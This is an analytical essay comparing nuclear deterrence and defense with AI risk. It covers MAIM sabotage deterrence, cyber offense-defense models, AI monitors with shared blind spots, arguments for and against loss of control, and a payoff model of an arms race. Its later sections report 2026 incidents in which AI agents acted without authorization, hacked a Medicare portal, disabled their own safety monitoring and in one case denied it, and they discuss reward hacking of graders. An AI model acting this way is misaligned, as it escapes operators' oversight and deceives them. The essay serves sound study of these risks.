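
*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence for this situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

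Their argument starts from the position of a country whose rival is about to build superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Either way, the country has strong reason to stop the project. It probably can, because frontier AI needs large, hot data centers that are hard to bury, most laboratories have poor security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. A government that understands this will expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt at dominance, and so has little reason to make one.

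The threats would escalate in steps. A country might first secretly corrupt a training run, then launch an open cyberattack, and bomb data centers only as a last resort. To keep attacks limited, governments would explain in advance what would provoke an attack and build data centers far from cities. They would also avoid protecting data centers so well that sabotage became impossible. The ABM Treaty similarly preserved deterrence by keeping each superpower exposed to the other's missiles.

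In its strongest form, the argument relies on the fact that rivals already spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks, so they don't need to trust each other or sign anything. The proposal is to make these activities more predictable and then use them as leverage for inspections. It also suits a world with several AI powers, because any one of them could sabotage a project that threatened them all.

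### Could anyone see the danger coming?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments monitoring rival AI projects would make two kinds of mistake. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. Or they might watch the data centers and miss a better algorithm, much as many officials failed to anticipate DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. Governments would also have to watch a dozen or more laboratories, and their spies could steal the methods they were sent to monitor.

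The Modern War Institute contrasts this with 1949, when American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test. Some American officials refused to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb even with this evidence, and a new AI system releases no such particles.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. That is fair, but it doesn't show that MAIM's threats of sabotage would help. Frightened governments may well attack by mistake even without MAIM, but a doctrine that treats such attacks as legitimate could make them more likely.

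### Where is the red line?

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves a little at a time. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask when China should decide that American progress has gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest the point at which a huge number of AI systems design their successors without human help. They think reaching superintelligence would then take months or years, which would leave rivals time to act.

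The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors halting frontier AI development, thinks this is about the latest possible moment to respond. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also finds the plan for inspections circular. A country is supposed to get its rival to accept inspections by threatening to attack if the rival crosses the line, but without inspections it can't tell whether the rival has crossed it.

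Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still work. The United States has hinted that it might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating the attack would have to be. But everyone can see when a power grid has failed. AI already does a growing share of AI research, and even METR, working inside Anthropic, could not measure the effect precisely. A foreign intelligence agency would find it even harder to tell when the research no longer depended on humans.

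### Would sabotage stop a determined country?

Sabotage would probably delay an AI project without ending it. MIRI notes that developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version. The computer worm Stuxnet likely damaged only about 11 percent of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI, and both continued more slowly.

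Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues have also argued that a threatened country gains little by stopping its own project, because that would leave it about as badly off as losing the project to an attack. If the attack might fail, the country may as well keep going.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can be useful even if it doesn't stop the race. A country that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, and it may choose slower methods that alarm its rivals less. This is plausible, but the benefit is much smaller than the one the Cold War standoff provided.

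RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China to build AI that matches people at most mental tasks. In the simplest version, a game played only once, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. This supports the prediction that rivals will be tempted to attack each other's AI. But in this game both countries carry out the sabotage, whereas under successful deterrence it would remain a threat.

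### The risk of war

The most serious objection is that MAIM could start the war it is supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could threaten massive retaliation for an attack on its data centers. China might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case its threat to attack them would not be credible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that if better security made secret sabotage impossible, only missile strikes would be left.

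Hendrycks and Khoja say critics should not judge MAIM by the rules of nuclear deterrence, because MAIM relies on preventing a project rather than avenging an attack. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. But Iran was much weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons. The closer precedent is China in the early 1960s, when American officials considered attacking its nuclear sites before it could test a bomb. They decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

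Mazarr argues that the Cold War superpowers were safest when neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would require each side to stay ready to strike first. He would prefer that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI while protecting their data centers and vital systems. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to be resilient enough to get through the transition whoever leads. Hendrycks and his colleagues fear that heavily protected projects would make rivals more desperate. Resilience looks safer as long as AI improves gradually, but their fear is more reasonable if one country can gain a permanent lead.

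### The case for a US-China deal

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls for a détente, or easing of tensions, between the United States and China based on an AI arms control agreement. The Soviet Union did not seriously discuss limits on nuclear weapons until it had nearly caught up with the United States, but Ferguson thinks China should want talks while it is still behind, because its weaker systems leave it exposed to an American cyberattack. He compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, but sees less restraint in Washington now.

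Ferguson worries that China might otherwise act first by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. It might do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwanese imports and leaving the United States to decide whether to fight over it. He thinks the United States needs a deal too, since it has used up many of its munitions in the war with Iran and spends more on interest than on defense.

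A country that is behind may want talks but not the deal on offer. A freeze would preserve the American lead, so China would resist it, and the United States would see little reason to let China catch up first. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1946, when Stalin turned down the Baruch Plan. The fear of an American attack that Ferguson describes gives China a reason to negotiate, but also a reason to build faster.

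Ferguson's strongest point is that two governments could settle most of the issue. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing capacity and nearly all the leading developers. The best model from Mistral, Europe's main AI company, ranked 114th on one list in mid-2026. Ferguson proposes that the two countries use this duopoly to keep models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos from spreading. Since GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits, an agreement would now have to start with stronger models.

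Such a deal would also need checks that both governments trusted. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes arguments that traditional arms control is a poor fit, and proposes new arrangements instead, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

The nuclear balance is becoming less two-sided. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. American planners now worry about deterring Russia and China at the same time. If each of the three countries wanted as many warheads as the other two combined, they could not all succeed. They don't need that many as long as each can retaliate, but if advances in AI made submarines easier to find, all three would have a reason to build more.

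## Can AI defend against AI in a way nuclear weapons could not?

The nuclear powers threaten to retaliate because nobody has found a reliable way to stop a large nuclear attack. Attacks that use AI may be easier to stop, since a model that can find a security flaw in a computer can also help the owner fix it. If AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers, some of its dangers could decrease without treaties or controls on materials.

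### Why nuclear defense failed

A technology is *offense-dominant* if attacking with it is cheaper or more likely to succeed than defending against it. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case because one warhead can destroy the center of a city, so a defense that stops 95 out of 100 still fails. A country's own warheads are also little help in stopping incoming ones. The American interceptors of the 1970s carried nuclear warheads, but their explosions could have blinded the radars that guided them.

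Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give a formula for missile defense. They apply it to missiles fired at a warship, but it also illustrates the problem of defending cities. The expected number of hits is

*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

Here *A* is the number of attacking missiles, and *D* is the number of interceptors, which the defender divides evenly among the missiles. *P* is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and *Q* is the chance that a surviving missile hits.

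Suppose an attacker launches 1,000 warheads, every warhead that isn't intercepted hits its target, and each interceptor works 90 percent of the time, which is generous to the defender. With two interceptors per warhead, 10 warheads get through on average. With four, the average falls to 0.1. But if the attacker then doubles its force to 2,000 warheads and the defender still has 4,000 interceptors, the average rises to 20. Even if both sides double their forces, twice as many warheads get through as before either side expanded. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could solve this problem by launching far more interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

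In the 1960s, US defense secretary Robert McNamara argued that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any American missile defense by building more missiles. When the Americans raised the subject at a summit in 1967, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin objected that defending one's people was moral and attacking was not. Meanwhile, the United States was developing missiles that carried several warheads each, partly to get past the defenses around Moscow.

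A mediocre missile defense could also have made war more likely. It could not have stopped a full attack, but it might have stopped the few missiles an enemy had left after being attacked by surprise, so its owner would have had more reason to strike first. By 1972 both governments preferred to leave their cities exposed, and they signed the ABM Treaty.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* he calls this d/acc, where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. His examples include secure software and defenses against disease, such as cleaner indoor air. In an interview with 80,000 Hours he contrasts islands, which could be open because the sea protected them, with the Mongolian steppe,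 where people had to conquer or be conquered.

AI could help with many of these defenses. A software company can have a model read its code, point out flaws and suggest repairs. AI can also monitor a running network for signs of a break-in. Futurescot describes a plan by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for "red" agents that search for weaknesses and "blue" agents that contain attacks in real time. Health agencies could use AI to spot an unusual cluster of illnesses or an unfamiliar virus in sewage. AI companies also use some models to check others for dangerous answers or suspicious behavior.

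Software defenders have some advantages that missile defenders lacked. They usually have the full source code and can search it for flaws before anyone else sees it. A missile interceptor can be used only once, while a software fix can protect every copy of a program at almost no extra cost.

Buterin doesn't think defense will be enough on its own, because he considers AI fundamentally different from other technologies. His *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also discusses a way for governments to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if the danger became acute. People could use the pause to build better defenses. Such a cut would require the kind of control over chips that governments are still struggling to establish.

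### What happens when both sides invest more

Whether a technology favors attack or defense can change as both sides spend more on it. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that in many conflicts extra investment first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. In 1940 Germany invaded France by going around the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the whole border, partly because of the cost. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have closed the gap.

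They apply the same reasoning to flaws in software. An attacker wants a flaw that the defender has not found, known as a *zero day*. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender *D*, each at random. The attacker can then expect to have

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

usable flaws. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker is left with 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. At 90 each the number is back down to 9, and at 100 it is zero. Better tools on both sides therefore help the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and help the defender after that.

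Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern under two main conditions: the defender wins wherever both sides cover the same point, and it can eventually cover nearly every point. Software can meet both conditions, because a repaired flaw is useless to an attacker and a program has a finite number of flaws. Missile defense seems to fail the second condition.

Defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that automated tools might cause this overlap. Anthropic's record of the flaws Claude has found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read, provides a little evidence for this (Anthropic, 2026). In November the company lowered some of its totals after discovering that many of its reports were duplicates. But these were repeated searches by one company's models, and an attacker using a different model might find different flaws.

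### A program with 100 flaws

The same idea can show how hard it is to keep an attacker out completely. Suppose a program has 100 independent flaws. An attacker finds each with probability *q*, and the defender has already fixed each with probability *p*. An attacker can use a given flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender has not fixed it, which has probability *q*(1 − *p*). The chance that the attacker can use none of the 100 is

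(1 − *q*(1 − *p*))¹⁰⁰

| Attacker finds each flaw (*q*) | Defender has fixed each flaw (*p*) | Average number of usable flaws | Chance the attacker is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a defender can improve a lot and still end up worse off. Fixing 90 percent of the flaws instead of half doesn't help if the attacker becomes ten times better at finding them. In the last row, though, the defender usually wins even against an attacker who finds nine flaws out of ten.

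The same arithmetic applies to missile defense. With four interceptors for each of 1,000 warheads, as in the earlier example, there is about a 90 percent chance that no warhead gets through. But the defender has to buy four more interceptors for every warhead the attacker adds, while a software company doesn't have to repair a flaw again each time a new attacker appears.

Still, the calculation leaves out several things that help attackers. A repair protects only the people who install it, so a hospital running old software may have a *p* of 0.5 even if the developer has reached 0.999. Developers also keep adding flaws. If an update introduces five that nobody has fixed, an attacker who finds each with probability 0.5 has only a 3 percent chance of missing them all, even if every older flaw has been fixed. There may also be many attackers. With *p* at 0.99, one attacker who finds 5 percent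 of the flaws fails 95 percent of the time, but the chance that twenty such attackers, searching independently, all fail is only 53 percent. Some attackers have a stolen password and don't need a software flaw.

On the other hand, a break-in is rarely as final as a nuclear explosion. A company can notice an intruder, cut off the affected machines and restore its data from backups. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who can spend extra money on finding more flaws or responding faster. When attacks are very cheap, the defender does best by spending all of it on faster response. Compared with spending only on finding flaws, this cuts the expected time that systems stay compromised by more than half and the defender's total costs by more than a third.

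*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who have to get through several defenses before anyone detects them. In this model, a small loss of defenders' speed relative to attackers does as much harm as an exponential increase in the number of attacks. But defenders can slow attacks down, for instance by limiting how quickly data can leave a network or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

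### What the evidence from 2026 shows

AI became much better at finding security flaws during 2026. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, helped Mozilla find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found two versions earlier, according to Techzine. Outside security firms checked 1,752 of Mythos Preview's reports on open-source software and confirmed that about 91 percent described real flaws.

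Developers patched flaws more slowly than Mythos Preview found them. In May, a month into Anthropic's program for using the model defensively, reviewers had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws, but developers had patched only 97, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*. Volunteers maintain many of the affected projects and suddenly had far more reports to read. Larger projects have coped better. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in October, as Martin (2026) notes in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

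A defender can also rule out certain kinds of flaws without finding each one, by proving mathematically that a program has none. This method, called formal verification, used to be too slow for most software. Proving the correctness of one small operating system kernel, seL4, took about 20 years of human work. In October, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

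In the flaw model, such a proof sets *p* to 1 for a whole class of flaws. Microsoft and Google have each attributed about 70 percent of the serious flaws in some major products to memory-handling errors. If a proof removed 70 of the 100 flaws in the example, the chance of shutting out the attacker in the table's second row would rise from 0.006 to 0.21.

The October proofs are narrower than that. They cover 239 test programs built from the libraries, and only inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They also assume a simplified model of Linux on RISC-V chips, which few servers use. A week later, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof for a whole program on x86 chips, which are much more common. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal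 Verification*, believes it is the first of its kind.

A proof that a program won't crash also doesn't show that it does the right thing. A banking program could never crash and still let a customer see somebody else's account. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that automated tools usually miss mistakes like this, because the software breaks an unwritten rule without visibly failing.

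Attackers, meanwhile, were doing better. On November 24 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Cheap open models were part of the reason. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the agency also said the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. These attacks are also fairly easy to detect for now, though that may change if attackers care more about stealth.

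The rise in attacks fits the early phase of Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory, in which better tools help attackers first. But their theory is about flaws the defender has not discovered, and the NCSC was mostly describing weaknesses that people already knew how to fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that even before AI, there were more weaknesses than attackers had time to exploit. A small company with poor security might have escaped attack for years because no attacker got around to it, but AI removes much of that protection.

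This makes the problem more solvable than missile defense, but not necessarily easy. In Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), the NCSC's Dave Chismon cites a maxim that attack is a technical problem and defense a political one. An attacker can let an AI agent try thousands of things and ignore the failures. A hospital defending itself has to find money for new equipment, choose when to switch off the old system, and make sure its defensive AI doesn't shut down the intensive care unit by mistake.

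Defenders may soon have to do all this much faster. On December 1 the NCSC warned that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaws. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency told organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours.

So far, 2026 looks good for well-funded developers and bad for organizations that were already behind. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side the overall balance favors isn't very useful, because the aim is to move it toward defense either way. That is sensible advice for software, but when one successful attack is enough, as with the theft of a frontier model's weights, it matters a great deal whether the defender can reach the last row of the table.

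### Why biology is slower

Software companies can send a repair to a billion phones in a few days, but protecting people from a new virus takes much longer. In January 2020 scientists designed Moderna's covid vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, so a perfect AI designer would have saved at most about two days. American regulators authorized the vaccine eleven months later, after trials on tens of thousands of people, and by the end of 2021 only about half the world's population had received a full course of any covid vaccine. AI might speed up manufacturing and help researchers choose better candidates to test, but researchers would still have to wait during trials to see who falls ill.

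A better model may not help defenders enough, either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. A treatment has to be safe and effective in almost everyone, a requirement attackers don't face. Garfinkel and Dafoe left biological attacks to later research, so their theory gives no ready reason to expect defense to win against such attacks in the end.

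The most promising biological defenses work against many diseases and can be in place before an outbreak. Air filters and good masks protect against airborne germs that nobody has identified. But installing filters in most public buildings would take years, and AI can't do much to speed up the work.

AI could contribute more by spotting outbreaks early. If infections double every four days, health agencies that notice an outbreak two weeks sooner face about one eleventh as many cases. The warning helps only if they have tests, protective equipment and the authority to act. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, and vaccine factories take far longer than that to build.

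### Guards with the same weaknesses

An AI defense can have the same weaknesses as the AI systems it guards against. Companies train their models on much of the same data, and many security products run on the same few models. Researchers have known for more than a decade that inputs designed to fool one AI model often fool others.

Suppose a company uses two AI monitors, each of which misses 10 percent of attacks. Only 1 percent of attacks get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10 percent do if they have exactly the same blind spots, and adding eight more copies would not lower that figure. The same problem affects the search for software flaws. If most developers check their code with the same model, they will tend to leave the same kinds of flaw unfixed, and an attacker whose model can detect those flaws may find them in thousands of programs. A monitor may even share the reasons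 that the model it watches has for acting against its operators.

Defenders can reduce this risk by using models from different companies, although those models may still have a lot in common. They can also leave the final check to something simpler than AI. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense when it tries to prove a program correct, because a small piece of ordinary software rejects any invalid proof. Claude can therefore help make software secure even if nobody fully trusts Claude.

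Someone still has to decide what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a proof covers only the description of the program and the rules that people wrote down. If an AI writes those too, the checker can accept a proof that relies on the AI's mistakes. People can state precisely what it means for a program not to misuse memory, but nobody has managed to define harmlessness for an AI system that precisely. AI monitors that watch other AI therefore have no equivalent of the proof checker.

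## What changes when the danger can come from the technology itself?

Companies use AI to monitor other AI because a system they are running might act against them. Nobody has to guard against a nuclear weapon in that way, because a warhead has no aims and does nothing unless its owners act. Plans for preventing nuclear war have therefore focused on people, by changing what leaders want to do or limiting what officers can do. Threatening a government won't stop an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

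### Nuclear safety works on people

Deterrence restrains leaders, and chains of command keep a panicked or disloyal officer from starting a war alone. Since the 1960s the United States has fitted many of its nuclear weapons with electronic locks that open only with a code, and launching a land-based missile takes more than one person. The direct line between Washington and Moscow lets leaders explain themselves before one of them acts on a mistake.

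None of these would do much about an AI system that had already escaped its operators. Suppose an American system were running on stolen computing power in several countries. China could threaten to retaliate against the United States, but the American government would no longer control the system.

People could try threatening to shut down the system itself. They would need to know what it was trying to achieve, and shutdown would have to interfere with that goal. Even then, the threat could backfire, because a system that expects to be shut down has a reason to hide what it is doing or copy itself elsewhere first. Cold War leaders faced a similar problem, since a frightened enemy might strike first, but they knew roughly what the enemy wanted and could talk to it.

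Threats can still influence developers before they build anything dangerous. A government can threaten to fine or prosecute a careless company. These threats would help most with developers who underestimate the risk, because a developer who expected to die if the system escaped would already have a stronger reason for caution than any fine.

### Accidents and false alarms

Nuclear weapons have come close to causing disasters that nobody ordered. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The breakup triggered several steps that normally arm a bomb, and a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had kept one of the bombs from exploding. In November 1979 screens at American warning centers showed what looked like a huge Soviet attack because somebody had run a training exercise on the live computers.

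In September 1983, sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov could not launch missiles himself, but his job was to report an attack to his superiors. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar did not confirm the launches, so he reported a malfunction. Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of an American attack that autumn, so reporting an attack might have been disastrous, though nobody knows whether they would have acted on it.

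These cases are the closest nuclear parallel to losing control of AI, because a machine created a danger that no one wanted. But the satellite's false alarm was an error rather than a deception, and Petrov could check it against independent radar. An AI system with goals of its own might show its overseers whatever would reassure them, and it might tamper with the other instruments as well. Petrov could also wait safely, but waiting could make things worse if an AI system were copying itself.

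The combined reliability of several safeguards is harder to estimate when the thing they guard against can look for gaps. If a bomb has four safety devices, each of which fails in one accident out of 100, and they fail independently, all four fail in one accident out of 100 million. The Goldsboro devices were not fully independent, because the breakup of the aircraft affected several at once. With an AI system searching for a way out, the calculation would be almost meaningless, because the system would look for a situation in which all four safeguards fail.

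In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a single nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and destroy the world. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, recall that another physicist, Arthur Compton, thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. His colleagues could largely settle the question by calculation because they knew enough about how atomic nuclei behave. Researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what goals an AI system will acquire in training.

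In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers had overlooked a reaction in its lithium fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The explosion was over in moments, and the designers could correct their calculations before the next test, but people who lost control of a very capable AI system might not get another chance.

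### The case for expecting loss of control

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, argued in Toronto in November 2026 that the danger can come from AI itself. Hinton said the central difficulty is that being intelligent and wanting what people want are very different things (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Making a system more capable therefore does not make it share anyone's goals.

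The usual training methods don't ensure this either. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to get higher ratings. A model can earn a good rating by being helpful or by only seeming helpful, and the rater can't tell which until the model finds a way to score well that the rater would have rejected. Christiano, who helped invent the method, and Hinton both regard it as a temporary fix.

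Automated graders have the same problem. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who explains that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely to happen again. A developer can improve the grader, but the model being trained is improving too.

Katzke and Futerman add a reason why an ordinary-looking goal could still be dangerous. Money, computing power and freedom from interruption are useful for almost any purpose, so a capable system might seek them whatever its final goal, even if it had no hostility toward anyone.

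Hinton also doubts that people could supervise such a system. He compares it to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult, and says there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. But people have some advantages that the child lacks. They can inspect an AI system's internal workings, choose how it is trained and test a thousand copies of it in advance. These advantages help only if people understand what they see, and Hinton worries that eventually they won't.

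In his first lecture, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American armed forces. Christiano thinks many people would probably die. He puts the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers keep moving as fast as possible, and he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even if governments slowed them down.

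He gave more detail a few days later in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Without a slowdown, he sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. He puts the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and considerably higher if companies take no precautions that slow them down much. Better graders should help with the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has more than a 50 percent chance of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a better method while speeding up AI research.

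Christiano also worries that a company might see the danger and still be unable to stop. If China could steal a nearly finished superintelligence, an American company that paused would leave whoever had the copy to decide whether to continue. So he wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets.

These probabilities are one man's judgment, though he has worked on the problem for many years. They depend heavily on how soon superintelligence arrives. Someone who agreed with Christiano about training but expected progress to take decades would see much less risk in the next three years and more time to find a solution.

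### The case against

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should worry about AI's power, meaning its ability to change the world, rather than its intelligence. They expect AI to keep getting more capable, but they think people can prevent a capable system from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that preventing this is hopeless, so they try to give the system good goals instead.

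Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI with methods engineers already use, such as giving a system access only to what it needs for its task, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cutoffs. They expect businesses to do much of this anyway, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. They also doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI. They grant that chess is an exception, since a human partner can hardly improve on the machine's moves, but they think few important tasks are like chess.

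Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about adoption. Before an organization lets a system make important decisions, it tries the system on less important ones. A robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owner would then shut it down and redesign it. A cleverer system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. They treat this deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine the system's internals and use other AI to detect it.

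They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research might show whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, until more measurements resolved the question. Igniting the atmosphere was a speculative risk in the same sense. The term describes the uncertainty fairly, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, and a developer would want the answer before building the system.

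Narayanan and Kapoor also think people should compare accidents with otherwise harmless AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Nuclear power never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. A country that ran an unsafe reactor suffered most of the damage itself, and accidents turned its own public against the industry. Their argument leaves out military AI. But the comparison assumes the damage stays mostly local. If an AI system escaped and spread across the world's computers, other countries could suffer as much as the one that built it.

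Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about adoption now looks weaker. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to what can go wrong while companies are still developing and testing a model. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. Testing a system on harmless tasks first doesn't protect an organization if the system breaks into someone else's computers during the tests.

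They still see the incidents of 2026 mainly as security failures, and they think known control methods would have prevented the most prominent one. They want companies to be legally responsible for what their agents do, and they think extra money would achieve more if spent on control than on alignment. They say control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in it, and they don't claim that the problem is solved.

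### The incidents of 2026

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents did things that nobody had authorized and that their developers would not have wanted. Most took place in May or June, according to Forlini, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In some cases an agent questioned in its written reasoning whether an action was allowed, then took it anyway.

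In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in September and said it was not believed to have exposed personal information (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). The direct damage seems to have been small.

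The breach shows how an AI accident could turn into a dispute between governments. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect that Washington had ordered an attack. If the agent had entered a Russian military network instead, officials in Moscow would have had to guess whether Washington was behind it. A direct line between capitals could help in such a crisis, but only if American officials knew what the agent had done, and the company couldn't tell them if it took months to find out.

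In October OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. One of the agents then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). It is unclear what these incidents show about the agents' goals. OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring, and did not yet have a satisfying explanation, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

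Overeagerness is the more innocent explanation, but an agent that ignores limits because it is determined to finish a task is still out of its operators' control. Threatening a government would have no more effect on it than on an agent trying to escape. The explanation matters more when choosing a remedy. Clearer instructions and tighter permissions may be enough for an overeager agent, but an agent that deliberately avoids monitoring might learn to avoid it better.

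Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured that the behavior became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, which gives companies time to respond. That early warning is a real advantage. But people only find out about agents that leave evidence, so the published cases can't show how many others hid their behavior better.

### A race between two countries

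Suppose two countries can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 60. A country that races alone gets 100 and its rival gets 20, while if both race, each gets 40. But racing may end in loss of control, with probability *p*, and then both get nothing. The numbers are invented. One country's average payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
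| **Hold back** | 60 | 20(1 − *p*) |
| **Race** | 100(1 − *p*) | 40(1 − *p*) |

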